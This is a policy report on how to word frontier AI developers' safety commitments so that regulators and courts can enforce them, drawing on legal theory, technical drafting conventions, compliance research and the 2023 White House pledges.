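# Writing Shared, Enforceable Safety Commitments for Frontier AI Developers

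## What a safety commitment is and what makes its wording binding

A safety commitment is a company's statement that it will or will not do something to limit severe harm from its AI models, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. This report covers commitments by frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Their commitments range from one sentence in a press release to a frontier AI framework, a published document explaining how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. It also found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

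Whether a court can enforce a safety commitment depends on its wording and the legal route used. A company can be taken to court over a voluntary promise, and a court may be unable to enforce a signed agreement if its terms are too vague.

Developers write much of the text of safety commitments because they know their models best. Legislators pass statutes that create duties and define who owes them. The regulators who apply these statutes in the United States are mainly state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. In the European Union, the European Commission applies them through its AI Office. Standards bodies such as ISO and CEN-CENELEC publish technical standards, which set out requirements that companies can adopt and laws can cite. Outside auditors check whether a developer did what it promised. *Towards Enforceable Frontier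 AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that governments accredit these auditors and that developers be required to hire them. Watchdog groups, which have no legal powers and lack the access auditors have, compare the promises with the public record and publish what they find.

### Eight elements of a commitment

Here is an invented clause, short but complete:

> Before Example Labs gives customers a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, it must test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Experts must work on the test for at least 100 hours with the model's safeguards switched off. Example Labs must finish the test at least 14 days before release and keep full records for five years. An update that leaves the model's weights unchanged needs no new test. Example Labs owes the regulator $1 million for each release that breaches this commitment.

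The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the count of operations roughly measures how much computing the training used. Each of the clause's eight elements helps a regulator prove a breach in a different way.

| Element | In the clause | What a regulator cannot prove without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Example Labs | That this company, and not a subsidiary or partner, had to act |
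| Trigger | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | That the duty had begun |
| Act | Test for help with a biological weapon | That the company left anything undone |
| Level of performance | 100 expert hours, safeguards off | That a feeble test fell short |
| Evidence | Full records for five years | What the company actually did |
| Deadline | 14 days before release | That the company was late and not merely unfinished |
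| Exceptions | Updates with unchanged weights | That the company's excuse lies outside the agreed ones |
| Consequence | $1 million per release | That the breach entitles anyone to a remedy |

Real commitments rarely have all eight. A good example is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI agreed to in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object in return for the promises in the memorandum.

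Paragraph 14 is precisely worded. It requires that, within one year of the restructuring, at least one current director of the nonprofit, besides the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Anyone with a list of directors can check this. The watchdog group Not For Private Gain (2026) did, and reported in September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, that OpenAI had named no such director, though it had added two people to both boards. Because the paragraph sets a deadline, the group could also tell that OpenAI was not yet in breach.

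Under paragraph 12, by contrast, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". This sentence names the company and loosely describes an act, but it sets no level of performance or deadline and requires no evidence. Almost any measure would satisfy it, so to show a breach, a regulator would more or less have to prove that OpenAI had stopped doing anything.

Other paragraphs fail at a single point. The directors of the new corporation must consider only the company's mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". That duty is strong, but its scope is unclear because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security. The same agreement confirms that the Safety and Security Committee may halt a release, but it doesn't require anyone to publish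 when or why the committee does so. Outsiders know that the committee twice formally asked for a delay only because its chair, Zico Kolter, said so when he testified in the trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Who can see the evidence therefore matters too, and the attorney general is better placed than the public because OpenAI must hand over the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

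Exceptions can also be broad enough to cancel the promise. OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California "subject to the NFP Board's ability to advance the mission" (NFP is the nonprofit), and that board is the first to judge its own ability. The agreement names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes but sets no penalty, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

Qualifiers such as "robust", "appropriate" and "if necessary" leave a judgement to the developer. Ayobami rightly objects to the promise that a developer "may pause development if necessary", because it permits a pause without requiring one and lets the developer decide when a pause is necessary. His replacement ties the duty to a defined risk level, so that a model at level 3 stays unreleased until mitigations reduce the risk, but it still includes "appropriate" mitigations and "acceptable levels" of risk. Qualifiers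 are hard to remove altogether, and legal theorists have long discussed the choice between rules, which fix their content in advance, and open norms, which leave it to be decided later.

Part of the same list also appears in political theory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. A commitment fails this test if it provides no evidence or carries no consequence. Rost rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design of the six governance arrangements compared, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

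### How words come to bind

A contract is the most familiar way to make a commitment binding. Each side gives something in return for the other's promise, and a court will enforce the exchange. OpenAI's agreement with California works much like this. The attorney general agreed not to object, on condition that OpenAI's information was complete, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a parallel Statement of No Objection the day after the California agreement. A pledge at a public ceremony usually lacks any such exchange. Even a true contract can generally be enforced only by the people who signed it or whom the signatories meant to benefit, so a watchdog group that finds a broken promise will often have to persuade a regulator to act.

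A legislature can by statute impose duties on companies that never agreed to them. It can also penalize a company for breaking its own commitments, as California's statute does when a large developer departs from its published framework.

A regulator's order that accepts a company's offer falls between a contract and a statute. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider of a model that poses systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. If the provider offers mitigation measures, the European Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The regulator then has an enforceable text without first having to prove a violation. The Commission has already used a similar power over online platforms. *Commission makes AliExpress commitments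 under Digital Services Act binding* lists the shopping platform's promises, which include a dedicated data interface for researchers and an internal team that monitors whether the company keeps its commitments. The monitoring team is an evidence element, which the company's original practices may well have lacked.

American consent orders work similarly. A company under investigation agrees to terms, and the FTC publishes them for comment before deciding whether to make the order final. One example is the notice for Workado, which sells software that detects AI-written text (Federal Register, 2025).

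A standards body cannot compel anyone to comply, so a technical standard binds only when something else refers to it. A statute may require compliance with a named standard, or may treat compliance as good evidence that a company has met a broader duty. A contract can also cite a standard. A company that announces that it follows a standard has made a factual claim about itself, so the law on deceptive statements applies.

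### Vague boasts and specific claims

Deception law is often the only way to enforce a voluntary promise. The FTC (1983) set out the American test in a policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material.

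In July 2023, after seven AI companies made voluntary pledges at the White House, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that this test already covered the pledges. The firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway. But it considered two pledges specific enough to enforce at once, one to test models internally and externally for listed risks and the other to report their capabilities and limitations publicly. The FTC had set a precedent by bringing numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for handling Europeans' data.

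The room for manoeuvre matters because American courts protect puffery, or vague promotional claims. The classic example is *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2000), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court quoted a standard textbook on the seller's "privilege to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific". A competitor suing for false advertising must point to a statement of fact, which the court described as a "specific and measurable claim, capable of being proved false". Nobody can measure "better", so no reasonable buyer would rely on it.

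A security case from 2024 is closer to the situation of AI developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company whose flagship product hackers had compromised, for misleading investors about its security. According to Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, the judge dismissed claims about blog posts, podcasts and press releases because none described the company's practices in enough detail for a reasonable investor to rely on. (The three writers' law firm had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on another issue in the case.) Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO* quotes one of the phrases at issue, a "commitment to high security". The judge allowed claims about the "Security Statement" on the company's website to proceed. That page described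 strict limits on employees' access and a password policy, but the SEC alleged that employees had administrative access almost indiscriminately and that one server's password was "solarwinds123".

SolarWinds had written the page voluntarily, to reassure customers, and that did not protect the company. A frontier AI framework is a similar kind of document, but the comparison has limits. The judge was deciding only whether the SEC's allegations, if true, could support a case. The page also described present practice, whereas much of a framework concerns what a developer will do later.

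A regulator's work is much easier when a claim includes a number. Workado advertised its detector as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent, according to the FTC. The FTC's summary of the final order says that the company may not make claims about effectiveness that it cannot support with reliable evidence, and that it must keep that evidence.

All this can reward vagueness. Suppose one developer writes that experts spend 100 hours testing each model, another writes that it is deeply committed to responsible development, and both skimp on testing. A regulator can check only the first developer's testing against its commitment, and developers' lawyers can see that vague wording is safer. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of moving toward such wording: its older framework called for work with third parties on evaluations, while the version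 it wrote in 2026 for legal compliance says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

This incentive has limits. The FTC looks at the overall impression a company creates, so a message can be misleading despite fine print and hedged verbs. Surrounding detail can also turn a slogan from opinion into a claim of fact. When Papa John's ran its slogan beside advertisements about fresh dough, filtered water and tomatoes, the Fifth Circuit held that the company had done this by giving the word "better" a definition. Pizza Hut still lost the case because it lacked evidence that the claim influenced buyers. By the same reasoning, "we test our models rigorously" might be read as a claim that the company follows the detailed testing protocol published next to it.

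A bigger weakness is that someone has to choose to sue. The FTC's earlier efforts largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI can do, but its attention has shifted. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. States have nearly identical powers, however, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relied on the state's own unfair-competition law.

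### Same words, compatible words, shared evidence

A developer that operates in several countries faces several texts, and people who call for "alignment" between those texts may want any of three things.

Wording is harmonised when two or more texts state a duty in the same terms, including definitions and thresholds. It is interoperable when the texts differ but a developer can satisfy all of them with the same actions and can match each requirement to its counterpart. Suppose one regulator requires Example Labs to finish its test at least 14 days before release and another requires at least 30. The texts are not harmonised, but they are interoperable, because a test finished 30 days before release meets both. If one regulator requires the company to keep its full test records for five years and the other requires it to destroy them after one, the texts are not interoperable, because the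 company cannot comply with both.

Mutual acceptance of evidence means that one regulator accepts the test results or records that a developer produced for another. Harmonised wording does not guarantee it. Two statutes could both require "a test by an accredited expert", but if each regulator recognised only the experts it had accredited itself, Example Labs would pay for the same test twice. Regulators could also agree to accept the same report even if their statutes were quite different.

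Harmonisation can also be limited to one element. Ayobami worries that two developers with their own definitions of danger could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions, so that one pauses and the other releases. He models his remedy on American bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios they used to test their own stability. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios (baseline, adverse and severely adverse), but banks could still use their own models to project losses. Similarly, AI developers would share a description of the dangerous capability but have some freedom in how they test for it. Their results would be easier to compare, though a weak test could still miss a capability that a better test would find.

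## Before 2023: what legal theory and standards bodies had learned about precise wording

When American banks run stress tests on themselves, the Federal Reserve sets the scenarios by rule, while the choice of model is closer to an open norm. Legal writers usually call an open norm a "standard", which can be confused with the technical standards of bodies like ISO. Lawyers had worked out most of the trade-offs between rules and open norms long before any AI developer published a safety commitment.

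### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver's 1983 paper *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* describes a hypothetical regulator who wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of keeping them outweighs the cost of replacing them. One wording of the rule bars anyone from flying commercially after their sixtieth birthday. Another bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables of age, blood pressure, eyesight, flying hours and other variables to disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

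Diver judged such wordings by three qualities. Wording is transparent if its audience agrees on what the words mean, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the drafter wanted. The birthday rule is almost perfectly transparent, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" looks close to the regulator's aim, though two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might be both objective and accurate, but applying them would take a lot of work.

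Rules for AI models involve the same choice. A duty that applies from 10^26 training operations resembles the birthday rule, since anyone with the training records can apply it, but the amount of training is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. A ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe" is an example of the second wording, and a table of passing scores on forty tests would be an example of the third.

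Attempts to fix the wording tend to bring the problem back. If the regulator exempts unusually fit sixty-year-olds, it has to define fitness, and it faces the same three options again. Adding a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", such as age, alertness and experience, can make the clause look precise while settling very little, because, as Diver points out, readers still don't know what each factor means or how much it weighs.

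Diver also suggested that a regulator could measure these qualities by giving a sample of readers hypothetical cases and asking them to apply the draft. Agreement among the readers would measure transparency, agreement with the drafter's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considered these measures expensive proxies, but the exercise would be fairly cheap for a clause addressed to a dozen AI developers, whose compliance teams could each apply the draft to ten imaginary releases.

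No wording is best in every situation, so Diver compared four kinds of drawback: poor compliance, wrong results, the effort of writing the text and the effort of applying it. Transparent wording suits heavy caseloads and harmful conduct that is easy to conceal. Flexible or very detailed wording is better where a wrong classification does great damage. A legislature with many members who disagree will tend to choose vague words, which require less agreement.

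Diver defended both a precise rule and a set of vague criteria. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted the precise one, the birthday rule, in 1959 while conceding that its data could not identify any specific age at which pilots became unsafe. Diver defended it partly because no medical test predicted incapacity well enough to replace age, and partly because 500 to 1,000 pilots a year were reaching 60 by the 1980s and individual hearings would have been costly. The Comptroller of the Currency licensed national banks under vague criteria such as the "convenience and needs of the community" and gave little explanation for his decisions. In 1980, Senate committee staff complained that the vagueness exposed the process to charges of favouritism, and that the office's own reviewers often disagreed with one another. Diver still defended the Comptroller's approach because the office received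 only about 120 applications a year, decided them centrally, and dealt with markets that differed widely.

Frontier AI looks more like the banks, with few companies in varied circumstances, but the comparison supports vague wording less than it first appears to. Diver's defence of the Comptroller also relied on the fact that charter criteria select applicants and are not meant to change how anyone behaves. Safety commitments are meant to change behaviour, and outsiders can't see much of that behaviour, such as how thoroughly a developer tests a model before release. On Diver's account, that is a reason for precise wording.

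### When to pay for a rule's content

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, companies, their lawyers and eventually a court do it later, each time the question arises. Kaplow treated the complexity of a law as a separate question, because both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

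An invented example shows how the timing of costs matters. Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 to apply in each case, while an open norm costs 2 to write and 1 to apply. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* and the open norm 2 + *n*. These totals are equal at *n* = 8 ÷ 0.9, or about 8.9, so the rule costs less in total from the ninth case onward.

Now suppose the technology changes so fast that the rule goes out of date after every five cases, and the regulator has to rewrite it from scratch.

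| Cases so far | Rule that lasts | Open norm | Rule rewritten every five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 11 | 20.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 22 | 42 |
| 100 | 20 | 102 | 210 |

The rewritten rule never becomes cheaper than the open norm, because it costs 2.1 per case indefinitely, while the open norm costs 1 per case after the initial drafting. At these costs, a rule is cheaper in the long run only if each version lasts for at least 12 cases.

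Even with few firms and a fast-changing technology, a precise rule can be worth drafting instead of an open norm if the firms share it. Its value depends on how often people apply it, including when a developer decides whether its own model is ready. Suppose a rule must be applied 12 times to justify the work of drafting it, and the twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 each release four models a year. A single shared rule would be applied 48 times a year, so a version would need to last only three months. If each company wrote its own, each rule would be applied four times a year and would have to last three years, and nothing in this field stays current that long.

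The cost of revision matters too. If the regulator can update the rule for 2 instead of rewriting it for 10, the rule becomes cheaper than the open norm from the fourteenth case, even though it still goes out of date every five cases. Any revision cost below 4.5 would eventually make the rule cheaper. The change clause, which is the part of a commitment that says who may alter it, how and with what notice, therefore matters economically.

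Parts of a commitment also become outdated at different rates. Duties to report an incident within 15 days or keep records for five years work as well for next year's models as for this year's. A list of dangerous capabilities, or a figure for training compute, may need frequent revision. A drafter can fix the durable parts and leave the others open, or put the less durable parts in an annex that is easy to revise.

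This arithmetic leaves out mistakes, which may matter most in safety. If an error could contribute to a catastrophe, the difference between 10 and 2 in drafting costs hardly matters. An outdated rule keeps producing wrong answers until someone amends it. Vague wording also produces them, because people misread it, so Diver described a move toward precision as exchanging one kind of error for another.

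Open norms can also become easier to apply with use. Once a court or regulator has decided several cases, the next company can follow the precedents, and the open norm starts to become a rule. This only works if the decision-maker publishes its reasons. The Comptroller rarely did, and Diver found that almost no body of precedent on bank charters had developed. In AI, a precedent about one generation of models may also be obsolete by the next.

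### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties of international agreements: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a party is legally bound. Precision is how clearly the text defines what the party must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the text, settle disputes and add to the rules. Each is a matter of degree and can be high while the others are low, so a precisely worded agreement may not be legally binding.

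A technical standard is typically very precise but binds nobody by itself. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty is binding and quite precise, but it gives third parties almost no authority.

The common legal phrase "shall take appropriate measures" scores low on precision wherever it appears. Abbott and colleagues list five levels of precision, from wording that leaves only narrow questions of interpretation to wording under which nobody can tell whether conduct complies. "Appropriate measures" belongs on the second-lowest level, for wording that has meaning only in relation to a specific situation. The phrase's scores for obligation and delegation depend on the context in which it appears.

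| Where the phrase appears | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Similar case in Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that a regulator and courts apply | High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| A treaty without a court | High | Low | Low | The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer |
| A joint declaration at a summit | Low | Low | Low | The Group of 7 |

The first row is much stronger than the other two. Abbott and colleagues describe imprecise rules with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty. Their main example is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, which prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The courts have spent more than a century working out what that phrase covers. Europe's competition rules developed similarly. Their drafters named the abuses they could foresee, such as price-fixing, and added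 a general ban on distorting competition for the ones they couldn't.

Where institutions are weak, the people bound by an imprecise norm usually interpret it themselves. Every voluntary commitment starts in this position. When a company promises "appropriate" safeguards and no court or regulator has authority to interpret the promise, the company more or less decides what "appropriate" means. The same words would probably constrain it much more in a statute.

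Exceptions work the same way. The test ban treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and nobody reviews the decision. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict some rights in an emergency, but a court supervises the restrictions. The exception to OpenAI's promise about its California headquarters resembles the test ban treaty's, at least initially.

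A precise rule can also be lenient. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and would take "drive slowly" to mean 40. A limit of 55 would be more precise, but it wouldn't require them to slow down. Similarly, a rule that requires 100 expert hours on each test wouldn't require any change from a developer that already spends 300.

Agreements can also become more detailed and binding over time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its members to do very little about the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed, binding rules. Governments couldn't agree on the details in 1985, but they had agreed on the subject and on a place to continue negotiating. That is a reasonable argument for accepting a vague first text, provided that someone is working on a more detailed one.

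### The verbs of technical standards

Standards bodies set obligations sentence by sentence. The ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting instructions published by ISO and its sister organisation IEC, assign a meaning to each auxiliary verb. RFC 2119, a short document from 1997, provides a similar list for engineers who write internet protocols.

| Verb | ISO/IEC Directives | RFC 2119 |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | Absolute requirement |
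| must | Constraint from outside the document, such as a law | Absolute requirement |
| should | Recommendation | Departure needs a valid reason and careful thought |
| may | Permission | Truly optional |
| can | Possibility or capability | Not defined |

By these conventions, the statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties is a permission, and a company can't breach a permission it has given itself. "Should" is stricter, because under RFC 2119 an engineer may depart from it only after understanding and weighing the consequences. If a safety commitment used the word in this sense and also required the developer to write down its reasons for any departure, an auditor could check those reasons, and the developer could still make exceptions in unusual cases.

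Copying a clause that uses "must" from one document to another can change its meaning. A sentence that states a requirement in an internet protocol would only indicate an outside constraint in an ISO document. A commitment meant for several legal systems should therefore define its verbs and use the strong ones sparingly. RFC 2119 says to use them only where systems would otherwise fail to work together or where the behaviour could cause harm.

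ISO and IEC also tell drafters to include only requirements that someone can verify, and to avoid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Shall take appropriate measures" doesn't meet this standard, even though it uses the right verb. The Directives have applied the principle even to plainly desirable properties, such as a product's lifetime, excluding them from the requirements if no known test can check them reasonably quickly.

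Applied strictly to AI, a rule that requirements must be verifiable would exclude much of what people care about. A developer can show that experts spent 100 hours testing a model, but it is much harder to show that the model would behave the same way if nobody were watching. A drafter who wants verifiable text will tend to specify hours, records and signatures, and may write a commitment that a careless company can fully satisfy.

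Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, faces the same difficulty in considering how governments might decide to lift limits on AI development. Finke observes that verifiability generally trades off against accuracy. Everyone can tell when a fixed expiry date has arrived, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is far more relevant but much harder to establish beyond dispute. Finke recommends setting a fixed period with a precise end date and delegating the later conditions to a new organisation, which would work them out during that period.

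### What people do with vague and precise wording

The theory suggests that people comply better when they know what a text requires. Experiments support this, with some important conditions.

Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, asked people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether participants expected a review of their work. Detailed instructions improved performance compared with vague ones, although the researchers had suspected that combining detailed instructions with monitoring would secure compliance but damage trust and the quality of the work. They tie the improvement to tasks like editing, in which people need guidance. The result probably applies to a developer that wants to test its models well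 but doesn't know how, and is less informative about one that knows how but would rather not.

For that second developer, what its rivals do may matter more. In experiments by Feldman and Harel (2008), rules and open norms had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about other people's behaviour, but different effects when they did. Ambiguity can also weaken the social pressure behind a rule, because people disapprove less of someone who bends an unclear rule. Frontier developers read one another's frameworks closely, so if one adopts a lax reading of "appropriate" without consequences, the others will know.

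Accounting research deals more directly with corporate behaviour, but its results are mixed. Under an older American standard, a company generally had to put a leased asset on its balance sheet if the lease covered at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease for 74 percent. The international standard applied to leases covering the "major part" of the asset's life and set no percentage. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) gave experienced finance executives a lease to classify under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which was to keep the lease off the balance sheet.

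A survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) is less encouraging about open norms. In it, 253 auditors at one large firm described 515 attempts by clients to manipulate reported earnings. Where the standard was precise, managers tended to restructure the transaction so that it complied, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the result. Where the standard was imprecise, managers tended to skew their judgements without restructuring anything, and auditors were less likely to correct those attempts too. The survey covers only what auditors noticed and remembered, so it presumably misses the most successful manipulation.

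Both studies come from a setting with auditors, regulators and shareholder lawsuits. An executive who has to interpret "major part" knows that an auditor, regulator or court may later disagree, which is a plausible reason for caution. A company interpreting its own voluntary safety commitment has much less to worry about. The lease experiment therefore gives some support to open norms with strong delegation, but none to vague promises that nobody else interprets. The survey suggests that some shading of judgements gets past even outside review. Both studies also give reason not to rely on a single number. A developer facing a threshold of 10^26 operations has the same incentive to stop just short of it as the company with the 74 percent lease.

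### What treaties add

Treaties offer a larger body of evidence on commitments between parties that are hard to coerce. In 2022 Hoffman, Poirier and co-authors published a review of 224 studies of treaty effects, 82 of which reported enough detail for a statistical analysis covering 53 treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

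The review compared four features that drafters can add to a treaty: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance, where treaties worked with or without it. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority.

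Precision was not among the four features, so the review can't show whether exact wording helps. It found no support for the idea that publishing information is enough to keep parties to their word. This is a reason to doubt safety commitments that offer only transparency, but not a reason to drop transparency from them, since a regulator who wants to impose a sanction needs evidence.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also had larger effects, and Poirier told Nautilus that agreements among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. A handful of AI companies would share the advantage of small size. But small groups of governments may also do better because they already agree, and a few companies that already agree might settle on undemanding commitments.

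The review also found larger effects around the time of signing than at later stages such as ratification. The authors take this as a sign that negotiation itself changes behaviour, through publicity and personal contact. If the same holds for company pledges, good conduct in the first months is weak evidence of good conduct in the third year. These findings are correlational, and they concern states, which can usually refuse to appear before a court. A company with offices in California cannot ignore a Californian judge, so enforcement should be easier to arrange for AI developers than it was for most of these treaties.

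### The least precision that courts will accept

Drafters cannot always choose vague wording, because courts require a minimum of clarity before the state may punish anyone. In the United States this is the doctrine of fair notice. The Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a law denies due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and differ about its application. The law in that case required contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in their locality, a phrase that sounds definite even though the rate is hard to determine.

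Diver connects the doctrine with transparency and gives some everyday examples. In 1969, a federal court objected to a university disciplining students for "misconduct" because the word gave them too little guidance. An Oregon court held that a state board had no grounds to revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct", since the statute didn't define the phrase and no rule prohibited what the dentist had done. The board could have avoided the problem by writing a rule first. But a rule can also be so detailed and cumbersome that its readers never find the part that applies to them.

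American courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Supreme Court explained that companies can be expected to consult the law before they act, and can often ask the regulator what it means. A regulator may still lose in court if it changes its interpretation without warning. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012) the Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a stricter policy on fleeting indecency only after the programmes had aired.

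Orders addressed to a single company have to be clearer than statutes. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme. The order did not tell the company to stop doing anything specific, and a judge asked to punish a violation would have had to invent the requirements. A regulator that turns an AI company's own promise into an order may carry over wording too vague for a court to enforce.

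The European counterpart is the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice requires legislation to be clear and precise and its effects to be foreseeable, particularly when it imposes burdens or penalties. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, takes a similar approach. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), it accepted that many laws are unavoidably vague and asked whether people could foresee the consequences of their conduct to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary.

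The clarity required depends on whom the law addresses. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicinal products argued that the legal definition of such products was too vague. The Court disagreed, holding that foreseeability depends partly on the number and status of the people a law addresses, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. A statute for about a dozen AI developers, all with legal departments, could therefore probably require "appropriate measures" and still be clear enough under either system. A fine would be more open to challenge if it relied on a reading of "appropriate" that the regulator had never announced.

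## 2023 to 2024: the White House and Seoul pledges, and whether companies kept them

The first joint safety pledges by frontier developers carried no penalties, so nobody had to make them clear enough for a court to enforce. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies, many of them also White House signatories, agreed to a second set at a summit in Seoul. Both texts are short, but working out whether the companies kept their promises has taken a long time, and outsiders still can't tell for some of them.

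### The White House text

The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), opens with a statement that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, but none of its eight commitments includes that duty. Companies promise to test, protect, share and report, but Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments don't explain how the results of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) should affect the decision to release it. A company could find that its model helps people make biological weapons, publish the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the commitments.

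| Commitment | Most rule-like part | Most open part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Use independent experts for all major public releases; consider five listed kinds of risk | "Significant attention" to each risk |
| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum | "Work toward" sharing |
| 3. Security of model weights | Limit access to staff whose jobs require it; run an insider-threat programme | "Appropriately secure" storage |
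| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | No minimum coverage |
| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Build a tool that recognises the company's own output | "Robust mechanisms", with no date for having them |
| 6. Public reports | Publish a report for each significant new release | Contents that reports "should include" |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None | "Commit generally" to goals such as protecting children |
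| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | "Support" research and education |

Of the eight elements of a complete commitment, the text usually specifies who must act and roughly what they must do, but it sets almost no performance levels or deadlines and no consequences. For example, companies "commit to publish" reports on new models, but a report published a year after a model's release would technically comply. Reports "should include" safety test results, among other things, but under ISO drafting conventions "should" marks a recommendation. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

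A company's lawyer would probably start with the scope clause of the July 2023 White House pledges. It limits the duties that mention particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model released since. If it means the day a model is released, the clause covers only a new industry leader, and a company could release the second most powerful model in the world without having to test it or report on it.

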